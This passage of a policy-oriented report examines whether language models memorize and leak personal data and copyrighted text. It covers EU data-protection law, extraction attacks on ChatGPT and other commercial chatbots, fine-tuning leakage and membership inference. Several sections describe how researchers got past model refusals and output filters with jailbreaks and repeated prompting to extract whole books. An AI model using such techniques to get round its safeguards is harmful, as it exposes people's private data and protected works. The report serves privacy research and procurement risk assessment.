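The two sets of experiments also used very different material. Luo and colleagues chose pages where a name, an address and a number appear together, much like contact pages, and their models had trained on web text in up to 101 languages. Maricato drew on the Pile, where software code produced the highest leak rates. The number of tries explains little of the gap, since Subramani and colleagues also allowed only one try and still recovered about 20% of email addresses. Document type probably explains more. Luo and colleagues recovered only 0.95% of addresses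 when they repeated their test with company emails on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model also trained on the Pile.

Models trained on the Pile show some evidence of plain memorization. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), GPT-J produced an average of 374 real email addresses from 5,000 prompts containing only blank email headers. Telephone numbers are also hard to infer from a name, so the 19 of 200 that Maricato's largest model leaked suggest memorization too. But Maricato selected the numbers with a text pattern, so some may not have been telephone numbers.

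The 21.3% for email addresses probably reflects both inference and memorization, but the published data don't show how much of each. There is good evidence that larger Pythia models produce more identifiers. It is plausible, given the 2023 result, that they also memorize more of them, but nobody has tested this properly.

### An experiment that would settle it

The evidence on the Pythia models lacks a matched comparison that uses unseen identifiers as controls. To build one, a researcher could take documents from the Pile's official test portion, which the developers kept out of training, then search the whole training portion and keep only the test documents whose identifiers never occur there. These documents should match the training documents in type of identifier, whether the text is code or prose, and how much of the identifier the prompt already contains. The researcher could then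 run Maricato's procedure unchanged on both groups at every model size.

The reported leaks would be inference if the largest model produced about 21% of the unseen email addresses, and memorization if it produced almost none. If it produced none of 300 unseen addresses, the true rate would very likely be below 1%. The gap between the two groups would have to widen from the smallest model to the largest to show that memorization grows with size.

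A second check would replace the name in each true prefix with another. A model that infers addresses should change its answer to fit the new name. If the model still writes anna.berg@riverton.gov after a prompt about Peter Holm, it has very probably memorized that address. If it no longer writes the address, the result would be harder to interpret, because changing the prompt can also disrupt memorized text. These checks would need little computing time, since Maricato's main experiments took less than 50 hours on a single graphics processor.

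### From Pythia to frontier models

The leak rate Maricato measured grew by about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Extending that line to a trillion-parameter model gives roughly 36%, but there is little reason to believe that figure, because the email results of Subramani and colleagues had already levelled off within the Pythia family.

Differences between model families can also matter more than size. Meta trained its OPT models partly on the Pile, but in the 2023 study even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model. The team could not tell whether careful data preparation or a slightly different mix of text was responsible.

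The preparation of training data has also changed since Pythia. Subramani and colleagues note that the developers of OLMo filtered and anonymized personal identifiers in its training data, which the makers of the Pile did not do. Because the developers of the leading commercial models keep their training data secret, outsiders cannot run the experiment above on those models without the developers' help.

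The Pythia results are relevant to an agency that downloads a small open model and runs it on its own computers. Many would regard this as the cautious choice, but a model with 7 billion parameters is not safe just because it is small.

### The European legal test

Whether a model can output somebody's address also determines how the law treats the model itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. If a model counts as anonymous, the town can store and copy it without treating it as personal data about the people in its training data.

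The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) at the Irish regulator's request. The opinion requires regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For every person in that data, the likelihood must be insignificant both that someone extracts their data directly from the model and that someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, including the extra information an attacker may have and the cost of getting it.

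The test covers every person, so a low average is not enough to pass it. Luo and colleagues report almost no recovery when the prompt contains few cues, but their detailed results include an English telephone number that the largest model reproduced with a score of only 0.20, so that person's data leaked despite the low average. The opinion also mentions that extracted personal data may be statistically inferred, so the dispute over memorization and inference may matter less to a regulator than to a researcher.

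Under the opinion, a regulator may ask for less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one open to the public. Even then, passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. The opinion names differential privacy among the methods that regulators should look for.

Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), which holds that merely storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) reports the regulator's reason, which is that after training, the model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". On this view, a chatbot can output personal data even though the model behind it holds none. The law firm VISCHER (2024), which disagrees with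 this position, reports that the Danish regulator also took it.

This reasoning fits poorly with the Pythia results. If a prefix reliably makes a model produce one person's address, and the model could not have inferred it, the parameters must contain the address in some form. The EDPB agrees that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model as mathematical objects. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), also says that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

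KC and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that existing data protection law does not directly settle how to classify information in a model's parameters. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are still a draft. Under the 2024 opinion, regulators should apply the latest guidelines on anonymisation, so the final text could change how they assess models. Chatzitheodorou (2026) explains in *It's all 'relative'* that, under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use. If regulators apply that to models, the town would be in a weak position to claim that its drafting tool is anonymous, because it has the original letters and could match almost any output to a family.

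The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest filtering personal data out of scraped training text or replacing it with synthetic data. The guidelines cover only private organisations.

A supplier's claim that its model "contains no personal data" is a legal conclusion that needs technical evidence. The 2024 opinion describes what that evidence should include: who tested the model, when, by what methods and how thoroughly, and what they found. If the supplier can't produce this evidence, the town should assume that the GDPR applies to the model.

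## Commercial chatbots: what outsiders have extracted and what developers report

Most agencies will buy access to a commercial model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that runs on the provider's computers, rather than download a model like Pythia. Public knowledge about memorization in these products comes from a few teams that attacked them from outside and from what the developers choose to disclose.

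### The 2023 extraction from ChatGPT

In 2023 GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, looked like the most private model anyone had measured. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Milad Nasr and colleagues had it write 50 million tokens. Because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, they compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text. Only 0.02% of the tokens belonged to a copied stretch of 50 tokens or more, compared with 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model not built for conversation.

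The team then found an unusual prompt that made the chat model stop responding like a chatbot and write raw web text. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal data, and 16.9% contained memorized details of real people, including an email signature with somebody's contact information.

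An attacker could not aim this attack at a chosen victim, because the prompt didn't point to any person and the model produced over 93% of the memorized strings only once. It would have exposed strangers at random, so someone looking for the family in the caseworker's letter would have gained very little from it.

The team discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI worked with them on a fix. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

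A follow-up test matters more today than the attack itself. The team took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. It completed 3.5% of them exactly, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75%. If OpenAI had run this standard prefix test only on the chat model, it would have missed more than nine in ten of the passages the model had memorized.

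### Whole books from four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract specific books instead. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025 they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 on thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the US. They mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. As a control they added a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended.

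The team first gave the model a sentence or two from the start of a book and checked whether it could continue the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team used a published jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals, with up to 10,000 attempts per book. If the model continued correctly, the team kept asking for more until the model refused, reached the end of the book or reached a fixed limit on requests. The team supplied no book text beyond the opening.

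Long outputs rarely match a book perfectly, so they needed a score that tolerates small differences without counting coincidences:

1. Find every run of words that appears in the same order in the book and in the output.
2. Join runs that are at most two words apart, then discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.
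4. Add up the matching words and divide by the number of words in the book.

The result is called near-verbatim recall. The 100-word minimum is stricter than the standard test, which accepts about 38 words. Outsiders can't check whether a book was in the training data, so the team wanted blocks long enough that memorization was the only plausible explanation.

These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers the second stage only.

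| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Requests to continue | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 171 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 52 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also yielded more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts, across all four models, recovered 10% or less. Extraction failed at the first stage for all four models on *The Duchess War*, a self-published novel from 2012, and on the control.

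The table doesn't rank the models. Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each one, mostly reported the single best run, and make no claim about which is safer. GPT-4.1's 4.0% shows how much the results depend on the method. The model refused to go on after the first chapter, but the team extracted more of the text when they started afresh at each chapter and repeated refused requests. They also extracted four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT website, which they could not do reliably through the interface for programmers.

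Famous novels are close to a worst case, because the web contains many copies of them and many quotations from them. A letter that appeared once on a council website is much less likely to be extracted this way. But the score misses some disclosures that matter for privacy. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote its own version of the opening scene with the right characters and scored zero. A paraphrase of the caseworker's letter would also score zero, as would an exact copy of its 12-word address block.

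The team notified all four companies on 9 September 2025, and all but xAI acknowledged the message. By 29 November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface. The procedure still worked on some of the systems on 9 December. All four companies have since released newer models, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on those models, so the 2025 results are only suggestive about what an agency would buy now.

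### What each protection can stop

A commercial chatbot is a model with several layers of protection around it. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that memorization happens during training, while the design of the whole system determines whether memorized text reaches a user. The layers reduce how much memorized text the chatbot outputs, but they don't remove it from the model's parameters.

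Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. It works well against a curious user who asks once, and it probably accounts for much of the gap between 3.5% and 75% in the 2023 test. It is much weaker against a persistent user because refusals are inconsistent. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled the identical one.

Output filters are separate software that compares a model's answers with protected text and blocks matches. Google's service stopped returning text in some of the Gemini runs, citing its safeguard against reciting copyrighted material, though the team found ways to continue. OpenAI also filters copies of books and news articles. A US magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million ChatGPT logs from before the filtering began, Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

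A filter that looks for exact copies misses lightly altered ones, as Daphne Ippolito and colleagues argued in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). In an example from the beam-search paper by Cooper and colleagues, the open model Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation of one prefix from *The Great Gatsby* 14.3% of the time, and two near copies 14.8% and 6.7% of the time. An exact-match filter would still let a near copy through in more than a fifth of answers to that prefix.

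Governments face a more basic difficulty, because a filter needs something to compare the answer with. A developer can assemble a list of novels and newspapers, but it has no list of child-protection letters, and sending it one would create another copy of every letter. A filter could instead look for patterns such as telephone numbers, but it would also block the council's public helpline number.

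Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send, which helps most against bulk extraction and the extraction of text that a model rarely reproduces. Under a limit of 300 requests a day, the 5,179 attempts on GPT-4.1 would have taken more than two weeks, but the Gemini 2.5 Pro run would have fit into one day.

Most providers also hide the model's token probabilities, which rules out beam search, the method that reproduced nearly all of the same *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B. The Gemini result shows that attackers can extract memorized text without beam search. But a customer needs the probabilities to run a matched comparison, so hiding them may well hinder auditors more than attackers.

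### What developers report

Some developers publish results from the standard prefix test. Ahmed and colleagues cite Google's report on Gemini 1.5 and Meta's on Llama 3, both from 2024, and Google has also published rates for its open Gemma models. Others have published much less. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues could find no publication describing how OpenAI built GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they could only guess that the company had tested it for privacy.

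The most detailed recent figures from a developer come from a lawsuit. News publishers, including The New York Times, are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in September 2026 the company described several measurements in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026):

| What the experts did | Whose experts | Scale | Result, according to OpenAI |
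|---|---|---|---|
| Searched real ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles | OpenAI's | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim copies (0.00012%) |
| Sent prompts about randomly chosen articles | OpenAI's | 710 articles, over 68,000 outputs | No copies |
| Sent adversarial prompts | OpenAI's | 19 articles, over 9,400 prompts | On average 2.3% of the text |
| Sent adversarial prompts, partly to non-public models | The publishers' | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of under 2.6% of the articles, on average under 4.4% of each |

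In a parallel case brought by authors, OpenAI says that at most 0.00007% of conversations reproduced text from their books and that the copies were typically a few dozen words long, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

These are one side's figures in a dispute that the court had not decided by mid-November 2026, when Hendrix (2026) described the case in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. In The New York Times' *Motion for Sanctions* (2026), the publishers ask the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations because, they allege, it failed to preserve its logs. To the extent that the conversations date from after OpenAI switched on its filter, the 0.00012% measures the filter as well as the model.

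Even if all the numbers are right, they measure only the copying of news articles. The longest verbatim copy the experts identified in the conversations was 43 words. That is a trivial part of a newspaper feature, but the caseworker could give a family's names, street and house number in fewer words.

Buyers also can't compare the published figures directly, because Google and Meta used the prefix test, while OpenAI counted copies in its users' conversations. If a model's system card (the document that a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) gives no memorization rate, a buyer can't tell whether nobody ran the test or the company didn't publish the result.

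### Why a low average says little about one letter

The 0.00012% figure is an average over 20 million conversations, so it depends on what ChatGPT's users happened to ask for. Hardly anyone uses a chatbot to recover an old news article or types in the first lines of a caseworker's letter. An estranged relative who knows those lines would type them in, and the average doesn't show what the relative would get back.

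*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* measured this difference on three open models whose training data researchers can search. The models reproduced far less training text when prompted with ordinary sentences than with the openings of training documents, and their near-verbatim scores were 4 to 57 times lower. With no prompt or one common word, they reproduced at least as much as with the training openings in three of four comparisons, though most of that text was licences, code and templates. The team warns that a low score in ordinary use does not show that a given document can't be extracted.

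Random sampling can also miss memorized passages. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 passages drawn at random from a collection of 10 billion and finds none memorized. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 0.03%, so up to about three million passages could still be memorized. The chance that the sample included the caseworker's letter is one in a million, so the developer could honestly report zero even if the model had memorized the letter.

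An average also hides variation like that among the four books in Llama 3.1 70B. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, found that memorization varied enormously across 200 books.

### Buying without seeing the training data

A town can run a rough version of the matched comparison on a chatbot, with web search switched off so that it can't look the documents up. Staff would give it the openings of documents that were on the town's website before the chatbot's training data ended, along with the openings of similar documents published later, and check the answers for near copies of the originals. If the chatbot completes neither group, the town has learned little, because in the same kind of test ChatGPT failed to complete most of the passages that the 2023 team knew it had memorized. The result would also apply only to the version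 tested, which the provider may replace within months.

The developer can test more thoroughly than outsiders, so the town should ask how it did so. A useful answer would cover the model before refusal training as well as the finished product, count near copies as well as exact ones, compare the results with text the model was not trained on, and report names, addresses and telephone numbers separately from ordinary prose. A single percentage is of little use without these details.

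If a crawler copied the letter before the training cutoff, the family is exposed whether or not the town buys the product, because the estranged relative can open an account too. The purchase can change what happens to text that the town has not yet given to anyone. For the letters that staff will paste in next year, a commitment not to train on them matters more than any published memorization rate.

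An agency can also undo some of the protections by adapting the model to its own work. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a writing task, and the models reproduced long passages of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

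## Fine-tuning on an agency's own data, and what later training brings back

If a town fine-tunes a drafting tool on its own letters, the model may memorize them. The new training may also make it easier to extract text that the model memorized in pretraining, such as the email addresses of people who have never dealt with the town.

### Patient names in a hospital's models

The published experiment closest to the town's plan comes from a hospital. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters at the Technical University of Munich. They wanted to know whether a model memorizes names that its task doesn't require. In each task the model read documents containing names and learned to produce an output without them:

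- sorting about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages into 52 types
- filling in a five-field form from 2,553 German pathology reports
- writing the follow-up plan for 26,306 German discharge summaries

To test for memorization, the researchers gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether greedy decoding produced the name. An easier version also supplied the name's first letter. The table gives the number of correct names for the discharge summaries, counting every occurrence of a repeated name.

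| Model | Before fine-tuning | After | Before, first letter given | After, first letter given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 1 | 25 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 | 3 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3 | 7 | 15 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 6 | 40 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 | 19 | 38 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8 | 83 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 40 | 90 | 70 |

The "before" columns work as a control. The hospital kept these records on its own systems, so a model that had not yet trained on them can't have memorized them. Its correct answers must be lucky guesses at common names or names copied from earlier in the prompt. Larger models gave more of these correct answers. Fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers in most of the small models but lowered it in the two largest.

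Even the jump from 25 to 91 is less alarming than it looks. The team repeated that training run four times with different random seeds and got between 29 and 36. In all five runs the model produced 12 to 15 different names, compared with 15 before fine-tuning. The pathology reports yielded no names in this test, before or after. On the synthetic documents, the extraction rate rose only from 10.0% to 11.3%.

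The fine-tuned model gave the patients' names much higher probabilities than the original model did. Memorization could explain this, but a model that has learned what a discharge summary looks like would probably also become more confident about names in summaries it had never seen. Comparing the results with those for similar summaries held back from training would distinguish the two explanations.

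English and Spanish names were extracted slightly more often than German, Italian or Swedish ones, by about 2 to 4 percentage points. This result comes from the synthetic documents, which reuse stock names such as John Doe, so it is weak evidence about real letters.

How often a name occurred in the discharge summaries only weakly predicted how often the 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced it, although repetition is the best-established cause of memorization in pretraining. Frequency explained less than 24% of the variation (R² = 0.237), and 100 extra occurrences of a name were associated with only about five extra extractions. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the team made each training step about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency.

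### Why a drafting tool is a worse case

Older work suggests the opposite. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on European human rights cases, emails from the US energy company Enron, and online reviews of healthcare providers. They had each model write about 4 million tokens without a prompt. The largest model, with 774 million parameters, reproduced 23% of the personal identifiers in the court cases, 14% of those in the reviews and 7% of those in the emails. These figures exclude identifiers that the original GPT-2 also wrote. Identifiers that occurred twice as often in the training data appeared about twice as often in the output.

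The two teams probably disagree mainly because they trained their models to do different things. Lukas and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue the documents themselves, so each occurrence of a name trained the model to write that name. The hospital's models learned to write labels, forms and plans without names. The town's drafting tool would learn to write whole letters, which is closer to what the GPT-2 models did, so the 23% is the more relevant warning, even though GPT-2 is an old model.

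A small archive adds to the problem because developers train on it several times. Szep and colleagues made 10 to 25 passes over their data. If forty letters name the family in the caseworker's letter and the developer makes ten passes, the model trains on that name 400 times, with little other text in between.

Three passes over a dataset can be enough to make a model's training records detectable. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 descriptions of drug side effects, each around 25 words. A membership test that compared the fine-tuned model's probability for a record with the original model's reached an AUC of 0.68 to 0.83, depending on which parts of the model the training adjusted. One of the smallest versions, which adjusted only 262,144 numbers in a model of 7 billion parameters, still reached 0.80. Savine also repeated one record 16 times in the training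 set. Given the first half of that record, the model reproduced the remaining 26 tokens exactly at settings where it nearly always picked the likeliest token, but diverged from the record after six tokens at more random settings.

Adding records to an archive can make the existing ones more likely to leak from a model fine-tuned on it. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each once, and fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on it. The same 25,000 prompts extracted 57 addresses when half of them were in the training text and 283 when all of them were. Addresses in the first tenth also leaked up to 7.5 times as often after the other nine tenths were added. If this holds for letters, each family added to the archive slightly raises the risk for the families already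 there.

### Removing identifiers first

One remedy is to strip names, addresses and numbers from the letters before training, using software called a tagger that replaces each one it finds with a placeholder. Lukas and colleagues cite a test on clinical text in which a tagger found 97% of names but only 80% of care-unit numbers.

At a 97% rate, the tagger would leave about 300 of every 10,000 mentions of names in place. If it misses each mention independently, a family that the letters mention 40 times has about a 70% chance that at least one mention survives. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation* points out that taggers also work less well for some demographic groups, so the same families may well be the least protected every time.

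Even after explicit identifiers are removed, a person's job, area, family relationships and history can leave sensitive facts recoverable, according to *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026). In a town with one fire station, "the firefighter's two daughters" could identify a single family. Lukas and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63% and 87% of the US population. Stricter scrubbing removes more of these details but damages the text. In their tests, models trained on scrubbed documents predicted new text about as poorly as models trained with differential privacy. The models trained with differential privacy still leaked about 3% of the identifiers in the court cases.

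Someone who knows the family can also find the surviving data more easily. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of medical and legal conversations containing made-up birth dates, cities and email addresses. Their attack prompts the model with a person's name to get, for example, their birth date. It then compares each candidate date's probability with the probability of the same date after a neutral opening such as "The date of birth is", which filters out dates that are likely for anyone. Adding a short summary of the person's symptoms or legal dispute substantially raised the success rate. An estranged relative could write such a summary from memory, though the attack also requires access to the model's token probabilities.

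Deleting records and retraining a model can make other records extractable. Borkar and colleagues removed every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the model again from the start, and found that the same prompts now extracted other addresses. They needed four rounds before they could extract no more. So if the mother in the caseworker's letter has her file erased and the town retrains the tool, another family's details may become extractable. The town would have to test the model again after each deletion.

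### Harmless training and old email addresses

Borkar and colleagues also found that their prompts failed to extract some addresses the model had read, but the same kind of prompt succeeded after the model was trained further on other text. Up to a third of the extracted addresses emerged this way, mostly because the later text contained a name that also appeared in the address. When the team removed such text, they could extract only 10 of 177 addresses.

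Zhang and Mireshghallah found a stronger version of this effect with training data that contained no email addresses. They used reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's own answers and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers rely heavily on this method to improve models' reasoning.

 For *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026), they proceeded as follows:

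1. Take three models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions and refuse improper requests.
2. Train each one on 1,052 short factual questions with answers from Wikipedia. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0.1 and an empty one nothing.
3. Before and after this training, ask for the Enron email addresses of 200 real people, in five phrasings with ten answers each.
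4. Ask in the same way about 100 invented people with invented addresses.
5. Ask the model to list any Enron addresses it knows, without naming anyone.

Enron's emails are public because a US regulator released them during an investigation, and many models have trained on them. Luo and colleagues had shown how often models build an address from a name, so the team discarded every address that followed one of six common patterns, such as firstname.lastname.

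| Model | Parameters | Addresses recovered before (of 200) | After | Real addresses listed unprompted, before | After | Refusals before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 1 (0.5%) | 10 (5.0%) | 0 | 16 | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 10 (5.0%) | 27 (13.5%) | 5 | 65 | 12.9% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 31 (15.5%) | 74 (37.0%) | 50 | 83 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

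The models produced none of the invented addresses. The share of DeepSeek-V3.1's listed addresses that were real also barely changed, from 82.0% to 82.2%, so the model wasn't just listing more addresses and getting some right by chance. Its refusal rate didn't change either, so fewer refusals can't explain its increase, which was the largest. Refusal rates fell by more than five percentage points in the two Qwen models, which may explain part of their increase.

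The 8-billion-parameter model scored between 78% and 89% throughout on a test of 60 exam questions. The test is too short to detect a decline of a few points, but it does rule out a large drop in general ability. A developer who checked only ability and refusals before releasing the DeepSeek model would have seen nothing wrong.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The invented addresses combined name fragments with two-digit numbers and couldn't have been guessed, so the fact that the model produced none of them doesn't rule out that it got better at guessing real addresses that follow a pattern other than the six. The "after" figures come from the point in training where recall peaked. The training questions were also closer to personal data than the title suggests, since one published example asks for a person's birthday. Rewarding a model for recalling obscure facts about people may prepare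 it unusually well to recall their addresses.

Zhang and Mireshghallah stress that they tested one type of identifier in one English-language collection and counted only exact matches, and they make no claim about other populations or languages. Their three models differ in more than size, so the larger rise in the larger models may have another cause. Many copies of Enron's emails have circulated online for years, so they are far easier to extract than a letter published on one council web page.

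### The same effect with books

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* provides independent support from copyrighted books. The study trained three models to turn a short plot summary back into the passage it described. After fine-tuning on only Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced long stretches of books by more than 30 other authors, in the best cases 85% to 90% of a book.

That figure counts every word in a matching run of at least five words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt. Across the tests on other authors' books, about three quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, which a model can sometimes match by chance. The effect of fine-tuning is still large. GPT-4o averaged 7.4% by the same measure before fine-tuning, and its longest run was 26 words. Afterwards, runs of 50 words or more covered 69% of *Coraline*.

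Two further tests suggest that the recovered text came from pretraining. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the pretraining data, brought text back as well as fine-tuning on Murakami did, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories brought back very little. The team also tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same books at three stages of training. The pretrained model reached up to 92% on their measure, the instruction-trained version reached 10% to 25%, and fine-tuning on Murakami brought it back to between 50% and 80%. Instruction training had made the text harder to extract, but most of it was still in the parameters.

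This weakens one popular defence. Szep and colleagues trained their models on pairs of passages, one with names and one with placeholders, to prefer the placeholders. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this cut the names recovered with a first letter from 48 to 3, the best result of any method they tried at that size. If such training mostly hides names, as the instruction training hid the books, later training could bring them back. The town should therefore test the model after the last round of training, because results from an earlier version may no longer apply. A supplier's test results may also no longer apply if the town fine-tunes the product after buying it.

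It is unknown whether fine-tuning on a town's letters would bring back memorized data as well as fine-tuning on Wikipedia questions or novels does. The weak result for machine-written stories suggests that the training text has to resemble something from pretraining, and letters full of names and addresses might well do so.

### Fine-tuning or looking documents up

Most offices that consider fine-tuning want a tool that can answer questions from their files. Document lookup does this without training, so a letter stays in the filing system. If the office deletes the letter there and from the search index, the assistant can no longer quote it. The system can also check whether a user may read a file. Fine-tuning allows neither, because every user gets the same parameters and nobody can delete one family's data from them. Lookup leaks in other ways, notably through overly broad permissions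 and prompt injection, but an administrator can find and correct a wrong permission.

Combining fine-tuning with lookup can make lookup less safe. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 3,000 real customer-support conversations, then tested them on 493 situations where an assistant must judge whether to share information it can see. The models' scores fell by 17% and 19%, while scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2%. Training on school maths problems had almost no such effect. In a separate experiment, models trained on examples of assistants using emails and files without asking scored 70% lower on average. Models trained on examples of assistants that first asked the user for permission scored less than 1.5% lower. A town that wants a friendlier helpdesk assistant could make it more careless with the files it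 looks up, and the usual safety tests wouldn't reveal it.

Fine-tuning makes sense when the town wants the model to learn a skill rather than facts about particular people. In the hospital's results, fine-tuning raised the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy at sorting financial documents from 12% to 87%, and its score on the pathology forms from 0.29 to 0.86. A hospital that must keep records on its own computers has good reason to want a small model that can do this. A town with access to a stronger general model should first try written instructions and a few sample letters with invented names, which may be enough to teach the house style.

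If that fails, the town can fine-tune on letters in which staff have replaced the real details with invented ones, and check a sample by hand for details the tagger missed. Training on the unaltered archive is defensible only if everyone who can use the model is already allowed to read the whole archive. Even then, the town should keep some letters out of training for a matched comparison, repeat the test after every retraining, and guard the model file as strictly as the letters.

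## Guessing who was in the training data: an attack using 4,000 reference models

Membership inference can succeed even if a model never repeats a word of the record. The technique is older than language models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces it to genetics, where researchers showed that an attacker could use published statistics to tell whether a particular genome was in the underlying database.

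### What membership gives away

Being included is itself a secret in some collections besides child-protection files. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Finding out that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have cancer, which the blood test alone doesn't show. Similarly, if a model were trained on one town's applications for a hardship benefit, finding out that someone's record was in the training data would reveal that they had applied.

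The danger of a membership test also depends on which document the attacker already has. An estranged relative who has the caseworker's letter already knows about the file and learns nothing from the test. The test becomes dangerous when the relative has a document that doesn't mention the department, such as a school's report on a child's absences. If they can show that the department's model trained on that report, they learn that the department has a file on the family.

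Some researchers think the danger is overstated. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) points out that an attack on a model built from general hospital records would reveal only that someone had visited a hospital, and rates the risk as extremely low. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that people can plausibly deny what an attack suggests when the training data cover only a sample of the population, and that membership is no secret when the data cover everyone, as in a census. Both objections are sound for broad collections but much weaker for a single programme's records, because people are in those records due to the thing they may want to hide. Deniability also depends on the record fitting more than one person, which is usually not the case for a school report that names a child.

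### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

A test that only checks whether the model's error is low confuses easy text with familiar text, since any capable model predicts a standard appeal notice well. The likelihood-ratio attack, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, avoids the problem by comparing each record with itself, across models that did and did not train on it:

1. Collect a large pool of records, including the ones to test.
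2. Train a model on a random half of the pool. Repeat with a new random half each time, for example until there are 128 of these reference models.
3. Pick one record and separate the models that trained on it, about 64 of them, from those that did not.
4. Measure every reference model's error on the record, and fit a bell curve to the errors in each group.
5. Measure the target model's error on the same record.
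6. Divide the height of the "trained" curve at that error by the height of the "not trained" curve. A ratio above 1 suggests that the target trained on the record.

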